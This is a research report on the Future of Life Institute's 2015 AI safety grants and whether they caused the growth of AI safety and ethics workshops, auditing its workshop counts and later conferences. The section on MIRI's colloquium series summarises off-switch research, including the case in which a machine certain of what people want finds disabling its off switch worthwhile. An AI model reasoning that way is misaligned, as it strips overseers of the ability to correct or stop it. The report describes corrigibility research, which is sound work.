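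The first workshop seems to have mostly gathered existing research around a new question. Specialists in attacks on classifiers, causal inference and formal verification seldom shared a program, and here they were asked how their methods could contribute to AI that people could trust with high stakes over the long run. The grants plausibly helped by giving Liang and Dietterich a reason to describe their work in those terms and by connecting them with MIRI. It is less clear how much the research itself changed. By 2017, Open Philanthropy had grown more worried that some grant projects were continuing work their researchers would have done anyway.

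The later turn toward values probably had more to do with new people and a growing literature. Hadfield-Menell joined for the second workshop, and Russell's group was already working on how machines can learn what people want. Most of the safety papers in the Future of Life Institute's (2016) roundup of the main NIPS conference that December were about inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring a person's goals from their behavior. FLI hoped for more variety the next year. Its money may still have contributed indirectly, because Russell had the largest project grant and was using it for research on how machines can learn what people want.

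## What does the figure of 87 workshops count?

This report has described about a dozen workshops so far. In its 2016 annual report, the Future of Life Institute said that grantees had "organized and/or participated in" 87. That total includes many workshops held outside the four conferences and many that grant money did not pay for, and FLI may have counted some events several times.

### The numbers in the annual report

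The figure of 87 appears on a page called "2016 By the Numbers", next to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 16 articles. Later in the report, FLI describes the same activity differently, saying that in the year and a half since the awards, the grants had funded 15 workshops and 5 academic courses, and grantees had taken part in "over 60 workshops and conferences". The 87 therefore probably covers those eighteen months rather than the calendar year, and may include some conferences. FLI does not list the 87 workshops or explain how it counted them.

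The simplest way to reach 87 is to add the numbers in FLI's text. The 15 workshops and 5 courses make 20, which leaves 67 for "over 60". If the courses were not counted, 72 would be left, and FLI would more naturally have written "over 70". This is a guess, but if it is right, five of the 87 "workshops" were courses. Either way, by FLI's own account, grant money funded only about one in six of the 87.

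Even the figure of 15 is hard to reproduce. FLI's published list of funded workshops has 11 entries, and some of those seem to have received little or no grant money. FLI may have added events from late 2016, or it may have counted the four short workshops in MIRI's colloquium series separately, which would bring the total to 15.

Other figures in the annual report suggest that FLI counted generously. In 2016, FLI's own members attended 17 conferences, received 15 invitations to speak and co-organized 4 events. These add up to 36, which FLI calls "an increase of 36 AI safety events from the previous year", but a single conference could be in all three groups. The 2016 total also can't be the increase from 2015, because Richard Mallah alone went to nearly a dozen conferences and workshops that year.

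The report also counts papers loosely. The list of publications at the end has a little over 40 entries, so the 43 "peer-reviewed" papers probably make up roughly the whole list. But the list includes a technical report by Nick Bostrom, a MIRI working paper and several preprints.

### A tally from the grantees' pages

In the autumn of 2016, FLI posted pages about individual grantees, which it groups under the heading *AI Researcher Profile*. Many of these pages list workshops. The tally below covers 11 of the 37 grantees: Seth Baum, Thomas Dietterich, Benja Fallenstein, Percy Liang, Francesca Rossi, Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, Jacob Steinhardt, Moshe Vardi, Wendell Wallach and Adrian Weller. Because it is partial, it can show how the lists work but cannot reproduce the figure of 87.

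The tally follows four rules:

- Only numbered entries under the heading "Workshops" count.
- An event on several pages counts once, and a weekend within a longer series counts as part of the series.
- The role is the most active one that any grantee or member of a grantee's team had: organizing, speaking or only attending.
- An event belongs to one of the four conferences only if it was on that conference's own workshop program. AAAI's spring and fall symposia therefore count as separate events.

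| Event | Entries | Role | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's colloquium series, May–June 2016 | 6 | Organized | – |
| Symposium at New York University, January 2016 | 4 | Spoke | – |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, June 2016 | 3 | Organized | ICML |
| Hastings Center meeting, April 2016 | 3 | Organized | – |
| Hastings Center meeting, October–November 2016 | 1 | Organized | – |
| Human interpretability workshop, June 2016 | 1 | Spoke | ICML |
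| AAAI fall symposium on embedded machine learning, November 2015 | 1 | Organized | – |
| Meeting on self-reference and formal verification, April 2016 | 1 | Organized | – |
| Meeting on logic and probability, August 2016 | 1 | Organized | – |
| **Total** | **21** | **7 organized, 2 spoke** | **2 of 9** |

The 21 entries cover nine events. Only two were at one of the four conferences, and grantees organized only one of those two. The roles of individual grantees are less certain than those in the table because the lists often omit them. MIRI probably organized the last two meetings, which are on Fallenstein's page. *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach* (Kumar, 2016) listed the second Hastings Center meeting while Wallach was still planning it, and it later took place.

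Liang's and Weller's pages show how the duplicates arise. Kumar lists three workshops for Liang: the New York University symposium and the reliability and interpretability workshops at ICML. Kumar also lists the symposium and the reliability workshop for Weller. Adding the two lists gives five workshops when there were only three.

Including more grantees' pages increases the overlap. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) has five entries, including the symposium, the reliability workshop, MIRI's series, and a separate entry for one weekend of that series. *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016) has three, including the symposium and MIRI's series. Together, these four grantees have 13 entries for six separate events.

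If FLI's whole figure contained duplicates at the same rate as the tally, the 87 workshops would be about 37 separate events. This is not a good estimate, because Russell, Selman, Rossi and Dietterich knew each other and went to many of the same meetings, so their lists probably overlap more than those of the other grantees. FLI may also have removed duplicates before it published the figure.

The lists also omit some workshops. Steinhardt helped organize the reliability workshop at ICML, but Kumar lists no workshops on Steinhardt's page. Baum's page has no workshop list either, although Kumar includes Roman Yampolskiy's papers for the ethics workshops at AAAI-16 and IJCAI-16 among the project's publications. Dietterich's talk at the 2015 NIPS symposium and his keynote at an ICML workshop on anomaly detection are listed under "Presentations". Adding these four workshops would raise the number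 at the four conferences from two to six.

A looser definition of "participated" would change the total far more. Dietterich's page lists 12 presentations, and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, lists another 19, including a TEDx talk, two panels at the World Economic Forum in Davos and a lecture at CERN. If FLI had counted all 31, two people's talks would have made up more than a third of the 87.

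### MIRI's colloquium series

The event with the most entries was the colloquium series in Berkeley, not a conference workshop. MIRI divided the series into four parts, which covered making AI systems easier to understand, making them fail safely, specifying what people want, and predicting how a system will interact with other agents.

Most talks took place between Wednesday and Friday, and Mondays and Tuesdays were mostly free for conversation. Each part also had a workshop of one or two days, where small groups tried to start new research instead of presenting finished work. People had to apply, but they could come for a single talk.

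Grantees gave seven of the 17 colloquium talks, and Dietterich gave an overview at the first weekend workshop. Some topics on MIRI's program were the titles of grant projects, such as Russell's "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning". So the series was partly a meeting of FLI's grantees, like the afternoon in Phoenix that February.

It also dealt with central problems in AI safety. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for example, spoke about how to build a machine that lets people switch it off, the problem in MIRI's "Corrigibility" paper. In the proposed design, the machine has the goal of serving a person but does not know exactly what the person wants. Suppose it calculates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40 percent chance of costing 10. Going ahead is then worth

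0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average.

The machine could instead announce the plan and leave the off switch working. If the person stops the plan only when it is bad, the average is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, unless it is certain about what the person wants. In that case, even a small chance that the person will press the switch by mistake can make disabling the switch the better choice for the machine.

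Russell's paper "The Off Switch", at the AAAI-17 ethics workshop, was evidently about the same research. Rossi also reused material, presenting "Moral Preferences" in Berkeley in the spring and contributing a paper with that title to two IJCAI workshops in July. The number of workshops is therefore a poor measure of how much new research there was, even with duplicates removed.

MIRI's series shows how much the total depends on the counting rule. The series is one event, or four if each of the short workshops counts separately, but it has six numbered entries on the eleven pages. Kumar also names one of the weekend workshops under Rossi's entry for the series, and Selman's entry names another, so counting every line gives eight.

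### Did duplicates enter the 87?

No public document shows that FLI counted these events more than once. FLI could have merged the lists before counting, and it merged the duplicate entries for at least one paper. Steinhardt and Liang's paper on estimating error rates is on both of their pages but appears only once in the annual report's list.

Still, some double counting seems likely. The lists overlap heavily, FLI gives no rule for removing duplicates, and it added up overlapping categories when counting its own members' events. "Organized and/or participated in" would also naturally describe a total made by adding up each grantee's activities. Such a total could be an accurate count of participation but much higher than the number of separate workshops.

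The public record supports a more modest claim than the figure of 87. Grantees took part in dozens of events in the first eighteen months and organized at least several meetings directly about AI safety. The presentations on Dietterich's and Russell's pages are nearly enough by themselves to show that grantees took part in dozens of events.

### How Open Philanthropy used the figure

Open Philanthropy repeated the figure in its April 2017 update on its grant to FLI. It used the 87 workshops and 43 papers "to give a rough idea of researcher exposure to AI safety ideas", not to measure the grants' effect, and said it was uncertain how large the program's benefits had been.

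FLI had written only that grantees organized or took part in the workshops. Open Philanthropy went further in its update, writing that, according to FLI, the request for proposals "has resulted in" them. Taken literally, this means the grant program caused all 87, including events such as the New York University symposium, where the grantees may only have been guests. Open Philanthropy published the update with this wording after FLI's staff had reviewed it.

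The figure is also a poor guide to how many AI researchers the workshops introduced to safety, because it gives every event the same weight. A small expert meeting at the Hastings Center counts as much as a NIPS symposium. Some meetings reached almost nobody new, though they may have been very useful for research. According to Kumar, Fallenstein's August 2016 workshop was for MIRI's staff and regular collaborators. It is probably the decision theory workshop that MIRI (2016) called a "veterans' workshop" in its September newsletter.

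The figure would be more informative if FLI had published a comparable one for the years before the grants. The 87 workshops average about 2.4 for each of the 37 grantees over eighteen months, which would not be unusual for an active AI researcher with no FLI grant. Dietterich gave 12 talks in little more than nine months, and at least one of them, the presidential address at AAAI, was part of a job he already had.

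## Would the workshops have happened without the grants?

No one can observe what would have happened without Musk's $10 million, but different explanations of the workshops make different predictions. The grants may have paid for workshops that organizers could not otherwise have held. They may have gone to people who would have held the workshops anyway. Or the program may have made AI safety respectable enough for researchers without grants to propose workshops on it. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same workshop.

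| If the grants mainly ... | New workshops should start ... | The organizers should be ... | Where FLI paid nothing, one should see ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid for workshops | after the first payments in September 2015 | grantees, including some new to organizing | little growth |
| went to people already active | before 2015 | the same people before and after 2015 | as much growth as elsewhere |
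| made the subject respectable | soon after the announcements of January and July 2015 | increasingly people without grants | growth, but only after the announcements |

### Dates and organizers

AAAI was interested in these subjects long before FLI existed. It held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. In 2008 and 2009 an AAAI panel discussed the long-term future of AI, including a possible "intelligence explosion" in which machines rapidly improve their own intelligence. According to the panel's conclusions, quoted by GiveWell, its members were mostly skeptical about an explosion but wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel, won an FLI grant in 2015. AAAI also accepted its first ethics workshop, for January 2015, before FLI had any grants to give.

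At AAAI, FLI's money mostly went to a community that was already active. The grants better explain the ICML and IJCAI workshops of summer 2016. Grantees proposed them after the first payments were due, and the workshops' subjects closely matched two of the grants.

Grant money may have become available even later than FLI's payment dates suggest. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the site of Katja Grace's forecasting project, assumes that grantees spent nothing in 2015, because universities usually take several months to process a grant, then 37 percent of the money in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. These averages will be wrong for some grantees, but if they are roughly right, very little grant money could have reached the NIPS meetings of December 2015, and not much more could have reached the AAAI workshop two months later.

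The organizers of the NIPS symposium on societal impacts and the second AAAI ethics workshop wrote their proposals after the January announcements but before the July awards. That was too late to be part of the earlier activity, but it is when one would expect new proposals if the subject was becoming respectable. In its call for workshops that July, NIPS also welcomed proposals on subtopics of the accepted symposia, in effect inviting workshops on privacy, military robotics, employment and liability, which the societal impacts symposium covered. But any new respectability at that point came from the Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and the news of Musk's gift, not from the awards.

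Many of the organizers also seem not to have needed a grant to get started. Toby Walsh chaired the AAAI ethics workshop three times without one. Michael Osborne, who had no grant either, had organized three NIPS workshops before the symposium. Some grantees were organizing workshops on other subjects at the same time. The NIPS program for December 2016 lists Percy Liang as an organizer of an optimization workshop on the same day as the second reliability workshop. It also lists a Veloso, probably Manuela, among the 19 organizers of a workshop on interactive machine learning. People like these would probably have run workshops anyway, though the grants could have affected the choice of subject.

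Paula Boddington, by contrast, is the best example of an organizer whom the grants seem to have brought into the field. Nothing in the public record suggests that she was organizing workshops at AI conferences before Michael Wooldridge's grant. The IJCAI workshop came directly out of the project it funded, and seven months later she was also on the organizing committee at AAAI-17.

By the end of 2016, people without grants were doing more of the organizing. None of the organizers at AAAI-17 was a grantee, and neither were two of the five organizers of the second reliability workshop. This fits the respectability explanation, though not perfectly, because one of those two, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was Stuart Russell's student, and Russell's grant may have paid for some of Hadfield-Menell's research.

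### The fairness workshops as a comparison

If FLI's money was the main reason for the growth in AI safety workshops, workshops on related subjects that got none of it should have grown more slowly. The most useful comparison is the series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas started at NIPS in December 2014. NIPS was due to notify that year's workshop organizers on August 14 (NeurIPS, 2014), five months before Musk's gift.

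The second fairness workshop, on keeping prejudice out of automated decisions, took place at ICML in Lille on July 11, 2015. Papers were due by May 1, according to *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), a blog post about the call. FLI named the grant winners two months after that deadline, and the first payments were due seven weeks after the workshop. The 2015 grants therefore cannot have paid for this workshop or for the first one, held within the previous seven months.

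The series continued. The organizers held the third workshop in New York on November 18, 2016, alongside a data transparency conference, and *CALL FOR PAPERS* (2016) already referred to "a growing community of researchers and practitioners". FAT/ML (2018), the call for the fifth workshop, scheduled it for two days in Stockholm in July 2018.

By then the subject also had its own conference, which met at New York University on February 23 and 24, 2018. According to the conference's site (FAccT), it built on several earlier workshops, including this series and one on ethics in language processing. A January 2018 press release (FAccT, 2018) put expected attendance at more than 450.

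The AI ethics workshops that began at AAAI-15 had also led to a separate conference by early 2018. Both subjects went from a one-day workshop to their own conference in about three years, although FLI's grants went mainly to people in one of them.

This makes it harder to argue that AI ethics could only have grown with FLI's help, but the comparison has weaknesses. It is unclear who paid for the fairness workshops of 2014 to 2017. FLI does not list the first two as events it sponsored, but it or a grantee may have contributed to later ones. The 2018 conference had grants and gifts from several organizations, so fairness research had its own funders by then, and the comparison may be between two subjects with different backers.

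Fairness also had advantages that long-term safety did not. It concerned systems that banks, employers and police forces were already using, and the White House had asked for research on it. According to mathbabe, people from law, computer science and policy were exchanging ideas at the first workshop. Many AI researchers in 2015 still regarded advanced AI as distant or speculative. A grant program could have mattered much more for long-term safety, because nobody else was pushing researchers to work on it.

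The technical subjects that the reliability workshops drew on may be a closer comparison. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2014 Workshop Book* (2014) lists workshops on robustness in high dimension and on software engineering for machine learning, and specialists in both areas would have fitted easily into the reliability workshop two years later. These specialists already had places to meet, and without the grants they would probably have kept meeting, but perhaps separately and without discussing long-term safety.

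### Open Philanthropy's review

In April 2017, when most projects had been running for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy published the most detailed public assessment of what the grants had changed. Daniel Dewey and Howie Lempel supplied most of the judgments. Dewey had helped FLI run the competition before becoming Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, and Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact with FLI. They drew on their experience of the program, the first-year reports of eight projects that Open Philanthropy's money had probably made possible, and a brief look at the policy projects.

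They did not evaluate the projects in depth, and they said repeatedly that their confidence was low. They also left most projects unnamed to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so outsiders cannot check the judgments or match them to particular workshops.

| Projects | Number | Would they have happened without the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgment given |
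| Others promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and groups in the effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program | 2 | No judgment given |

Several members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible, were working on AI risk well before 2015. Open Philanthropy judged only nine of the 37 funded projects unlikely to have happened without the program. Up to 14 others might have gone ahead in some form. If the groups in the table do not overlap, they cover 29 awards and leave eight undescribed.

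Even the nine may not have needed this program. Open Philanthropy thought it might have been interested in funding them itself if FLI had not, but it made that judgment in 2017, after learning about the projects through the competition. Without the grants, some of those researchers might have found support a year or two later, in which case the program brought their work forward. Others might have moved on to something else.

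Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its $1,186,000 had added. About eight of the 37 projects were below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. After a year, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by giving other projects less. Open Philanthropy thought its money probably had a relatively small effect on the program's broader benefits, since the program would have gone ahead without it.

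Open Philanthropy also influenced the choice of projects through Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who advised it and sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that he thought deserved a second look. Ten of them reached the second round, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that these four would probably have gone no further without him.

The review may be biased in the grant's favor, because Open Philanthropy was judging its own grant, Dewey was judging a program he had helped run, and FLI's staff saw the text before publication. But Open Philanthropy also published some criticism. Lempel thought the grant had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth his time. In its write-up of the original grant, Open Philanthropy had complained that the early applications included far fewer very strong proposals than FLI's estimate had implied. The admission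 that many projects might have happened anyway is more credible than the praise, because it makes the funder's own decision look less important.

This was also consistent with what Open Philanthropy had expected. In the same write-up, Open Philanthropy considered it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found other funders, but far from clear that most would. That possibility did not bother Open Philanthropy much, because it also wanted the field's first formal call for proposals to succeed. It worried that rejecting good applicants might discourage them from working on AI safety at all.

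By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more concerned about relabeling, in which a researcher describes an existing project in terms of AI safety, wins a grant and carries on with much the same work. It did not say how many projects it had in mind. FLI had warned applicants that it would reject relabeled projects, but reviewers cannot easily tell whether an idea is new or has only been described differently.

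Relabeling existing work as AI safety is less wasteful for workshops than for research. Someone who has worked on formal verification for ten years may present nothing new at a safety workshop and still meet people with different problems. But relabeling makes growth hard to measure. AI Impacts estimates that spending on AI safety rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. If grantees spent 37 percent of their $6.7 million in grants in 2016, they spent about $2.5 million, or three quarters of that year's increase.

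Some of the increase may be older research that AI Impacts began counting only when FLI funded it. AI Impacts left out research on verification, control and transparency by people outside the AI safety community, but included projects of the same kind once they had an FLI grant. The increase is therefore weaker evidence that the grants drove the field's growth than it first appears.

### Other causes

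Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Bostrom, who later won the center grant, argued that a machine with human-level intelligence might soon become far more intelligent than people and could then pursue a badly chosen goal with disastrous results. In one example, an AI that manages a paperclip factory turns the Earth into paperclips. AI Impacts dates the field's rapid growth from the book's publication.

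The book came out a month after the deadline for AAAI-15 workshop proposals, so it is unlikely to have prompted the ethics workshop there, though some authors may have read it before submitting papers in October. It could have influenced every later workshop, but it probably also helped bring about the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift. To that extent, it was an earlier cause of the grants and can't be treated simply as an alternative explanation for the workshops.

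The open letter of January 2015 is even harder to separate from the program. GiveWell wrote that summer that mainstream computer scientists had paid limited attention to the risks of advanced AI before the letter. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind. GiveWell was unsure how many of them thought losing control of an AI system was a real problem, since the letter covered many other issues. A workshop organizer could still cite the signatories when proposing a workshop on AI risk.

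Musk's gift came four days after the letter, and no conference deadline is known to have fallen between the two, so the dates do not establish which of them encouraged that spring's workshop proposals. A little evidence from outside the conferences supports the letter's influence. According to Open Philanthropy, a program director at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of computer science research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grant program had played any part. It suspected a connection between the grant program's publicity and a US military research program on explainable AI, but had no direct evidence.

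Meanwhile, the conferences were growing quickly for reasons that had little to do with safety. Attendance at NIPS was 1,354 in 2010, 2,581 in 2014, 3,852 in 2015, 5,231 in 2016 and 8,008 in 2017 (NeurIPS, 2020). It grew by an average of about 17 percent a year up to 2014 and 42 percent a year over the next two years. AAAI's attendance rose from 1,289 in 2016 to 1,833 in 2017, according to slides from Japan's science and technology agency, JST. *AI conference attendance*, by AI Impacts, reports that six of the largest AI conferences grew by an average of 21 percent a year from 2011 to 2018.

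Almost anything that researchers did at NIPS became more common just after FLI announced its grants, so a rise in the number of safety workshops would be weak evidence by itself that the grants had an effect. A rise in their share of the program would be better evidence. NIPS had 37 workshops in 2014, and only the fairness workshop had a title with an obvious link to safety or ethics. At the same share, one or two of the 50 workshops in 2016 would have had such a title.

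The 2016 program had the reliability workshop, the interpretability workshop and one on public views of machine learning, which makes two or three safety workshops, depending on whether interpretability counts. The share seems to have risen slightly, but the numbers are so small that the rise depends on a single workshop. The fairness workshop moved to another event that year, which reduced the NIPS total by one.

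Much of the growth at NIPS also had to do with deep learning, the method behind most of the field's recent successes. Open Philanthropy noted in its original write-up that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the projects FLI funded. FLI had told finalists that they were more likely to succeed if they asked for less than $100,000. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and Open Philanthropy thought that some strong proposals from leading institutions may have dropped out for this reason. The grants may therefore have influenced machine learning researchers less than one would expect from their total value.

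*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, described safety problems that machine learning researchers could study with existing systems, which made the subject easier to propose as a technical workshop. But proposals for that summer's ICML and IJCAI workshops had closed months earlier, so the paper can only have affected meetings from the end of 2016 on. It also wasn't entirely separate from FLI's program, since one co-author, Steinhardt, had a grant and another, Amodei, had helped choose the winners.

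Companies also came in too late to explain the first workshops. AI Impacts estimates that DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had joined near the end of the year. OpenAI and Google Brain probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. DeepMind had more influence than you would expect from these numbers, because its researchers worked closely with others. By 2016 they were meeting weekly with people from the Future of Humanity Institute. One joint paper, presented at a mainstream AI conference, was on how to interrupt a learning system repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek interruption.

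The Future of Humanity Institute sent researchers to NIPS, ICML and IJCAI in 2016 in an attempt to work more closely with the machine learning community. Owain Evans had an FLI grant, but he also held a fellowship in a program named after another donor, Alexander Tamas, so his two NIPS workshop papers that year might have appeared without FLI's money.

Organizers could find other sponsors too, at least for technical subjects. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence sponsored a 2016 NIPS workshop on efficient neural networks, whose organizers offered some participants help with travel and registration, according to NeurIPS. The second reliability workshop also had sponsors other than FLI, so by then a workshop on AI safety could get money elsewhere. Finding other sponsors would have been harder in the summer of 2015, because Open Philanthropy was only starting to fund the subject and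 the Leverhulme Centre had not yet opened. Any need for FLI's money was therefore probably greatest in the first year after the awards.

### How many workshops needed the money?

If FLI's count of 15 funded workshops is complete, a rough upper limit on the number that needed grant money to cover their costs is 15. Only two of the 11 workshops on FLI's published list were at the four main conferences. If the 15 include those 11, the other four could also have been at those conferences, for a total of at most six.

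FLI's program supported at least four events, counting only those with some confirmation beyond FLI's total. Two were workshops at AI conferences. Open Philanthropy confirmed that the program had supported the ICML reliability workshop, and the organizers of the IJCAI ethics workshop thanked FLI for money for bursaries. The other two were Wendell Wallach's first two Hastings Center meetings, in April and the autumn of 2016.

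| Workshops and meetings to the end of 2016 | At the four conferences | All events |
|---|---|---|
| Received grant money | 2 to 6 | 4 to 15 |
| Would not have happened without it | 0 to 6 | 0 to 15 |

The second row starts at zero because no public source says that any of these events would otherwise have been canceled. Zero is a very cautious figure for Wallach's meetings, since FLI made a grant specifically for that series and he would have had to find another funder without it. It is a more realistic possibility for the conference workshops, because the conferences supplied the rooms and the organizers worked for free. For example, the organizers at IJCAI could have held their workshop without the bursaries, though with a smaller or less varied audience.

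The limits apply only to workshop costs. They exclude FLI's separate sponsorship, and probably also the salaries that gave people like Boddington time to organize. A workshop with no grant money in its budget could therefore still have depended on someone's grant.

Workshops that the grants encouraged by making safety more respectable are even harder to count. A professor without a grant might have seen that the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI had both accepted FLI's money, concluded that safety was now a normal subject, and proposed a workshop on it. FLI would have partly caused that workshop, but it would not appear in FLI's accounts, and the professor might not remember what had prompted the idea. The same reasoning could have influenced the workshop chairs who accepted the proposal. There is no obvious upper limit on how many workshops started this way.

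The competition may have had a similar effect on people who lost. Nearly 300 applicants wrote proposals on AI safety, and about 260 were turned down. Some must have spent several days thinking about what their field could contribute. Open Philanthropy listed this among the program's likely benefits, along with making safety research seem more legitimate, but did not know how large these benefits were. Some losing applicants may have gone on to propose workshops anyway, and others may have lost interest.

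Comparing the applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed out could be a better test than any of the earlier comparisons, because their projects were probably of similar quality. If the winners organized many more safety workshops over the next few years, that would suggest that the money mattered. A small difference would suggest that FLI had mostly picked active people. This comparison would still miss any change in reputation that affected both groups equally. Only people with access to FLI's files could make it, because Open Philanthropy said it could not share the rejected proposals.

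## Did the workshops continue after the grants were spent?

The workshops continued, and most of the growth came after the 2015 money ran out around the end of 2018. This suggests that the grants alone did not sustain them. By then, AI ethics had its own annual conference, and researchers were starting new safety workshops at AAAI, IJCAI, ICLR and NeurIPS. Few of the people who organized the new workshops had held a 2015 grant.

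### The last payments and the 2018 grants

*And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) describes a plan to spread the 2015 money over three years, which fits the scheduled end of the longer projects in August 2018. The *2018 Annual Report* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) shows that FLI was still paying for some of this research in 2018. The amount was probably small, because FLI spent about $2.25 million on research that year and most of it went to a second round of grants. Universities may have taken some months to spend their last instalments, so the 2015 money probably ran out gradually in late 2018 and 2019.

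In the second round, 181 teams asked for $47 million, and FLI awarded $2 million to ten of them, or about one in 18, compared with one in eight in 2015. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) reports that the money was part of Musk's original $10 million. FLI now wanted research specifically on artificial general intelligence. Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans, who had held 2015 grants, won again.

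Evans received $225,000 to study "factored cognition", the idea of splitting a hard piece of reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. If this works, a person could supervise a very capable AI system with help from many copies of an earlier version, each doing one small task. Evans's team planned to test the idea with people standing in for the AI.

Of the ten projects summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, only Allan Dafoe's $276,000 program on governing AI includes workshops among its planned outputs. FLI also spent at most 12 percent of its 2018 budget, or $360,000, on conferences and workshops, mainly to prepare its own meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2019. The second round of grants therefore paid little directly toward workshops. But some researchers in the field still had FLI money after 2018, so the end of the 2015 grants is a less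 clean test of whether the workshops could continue without it.

### From an ethics workshop to a conference

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) replaced the AAAI ethics workshops of 2015 to 2017. *New Conference* (2017), an announcement by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), invited papers by October 31 for a meeting in New Orleans the following February. The retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018) reports that more than 300 people registered and the conference sold out. That was several times the size of a typical AAAI workshop.

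The longer 2015 grants were still running at that point, and grantees had a large part in the conference. Francesca Rossi and Vincent Conitzer sat on its five-person steering committee. Paula Boddington, from Michael Wooldridge's project, and Wendell Wallach spoke on the opening panel about superhuman intelligence. FLI sponsored the conference alongside the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (a nonprofit that also donated to FLI), DeepMind, IBM, the accounting firm PwC and Tulane University. AIES gave free registration and a travel grant to 20 of the 65 students who applied.

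The second conference, in Honolulu in January 2019, was the first after the planned end of the grants. It had ten sponsors: Google, DeepMind, IBM, Facebook, Amazon, PwC, the National Science Foundation, the Partnership on AI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and FLI. AIES does not list the amounts they gave, but with nine other sponsors, the conference could probably have gone ahead without FLI.

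Grantees also became less prominent among the speakers. They had co-written 3 of the 10 ordinary papers at the last AAAI ethics workshop, but in the main sessions at AIES they co-wrote 5 of 32 papers in 2018 and 2 of 34 in 2019. Two former grantees, Rossi and Conitzer, still helped to run the conference as members of its steering committee.

The 2025 program guide from AIES gives the number of papers for every year:

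| Year | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 |

(Elsewhere in the same guide, the program chairs count 57 papers in 2018.) The conference accepted between 29 and 38 percent of submissions each year, so it did not grow by lowering its standards.

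Submissions rose by 36 percent in the first year after the grants, changed little between 2021 and 2023, and then more than tripled in two years. The last increase followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and many of the 2025 papers are about large language models. The grant program ended in 2018, so it is unlikely to explain that increase.

AIES was still running in 2026, with its ninth conference scheduled for October in Malmö, Sweden. Companies now provide much of the sponsorship. *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, a copy of the conference's Wikipedia article, lists Google, Lenovo, IBM Research and the National Science Foundation as sponsors in 2025. Before the next meeting, AIES's *Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) listed Google as a gold sponsor and IBM as a silver one. At the prices in AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities*, those two sponsorships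 together cost $30,000.

### New safety workshops from 2019

On January 27, 2019, while AIES was meeting in Honolulu, AAAI held a separate workshop on AI safety in the same city. Ethics and safety had shared a program in Phoenix three years earlier, but now each had enough papers for its own event. Rossi took part in both and gave a keynote on "ethically bounded AI" at the safety workshop, according to CSER.

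The workshop, known as SafeAI, leaned toward engineering. *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2019) lists five editors, from a French government research agency, three universities and the defense company Lockheed Martin. The other keynote speaker came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and talked about assurance for autonomous systems. Many of these people worked on cars, aircraft and other machines that engineers already had to certify as safe, so they had reasons to meet that did not depend on FLI.

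A related workshop, AISafety, took place at IJCAI in Macao that August. Few of the organizers of these and two other workshops had held 2015 grants, as the table shows. Editors are counted as organizers where only the proceedings name the people in charge. A dash means no sponsor is known.

| Workshop | Organizers | With a 2015 grant | With a 2018 grant | From FLI | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
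| SafeAI, AAAI, January 2019 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Security and privacy, ICML, June 2019 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| AISafety, IJCAI, August 2019 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | CSER |
| SafeAI, AAAI, 2020 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Cooperative AI, NeurIPS, December 2020 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | DeepMind, Knowledge 4 All, Partnership on AI |
| SafeAI, AAAI, February 2021 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |

By comparison, four of the six organizers of the first reliability workshop, in 2016, had been grantees.

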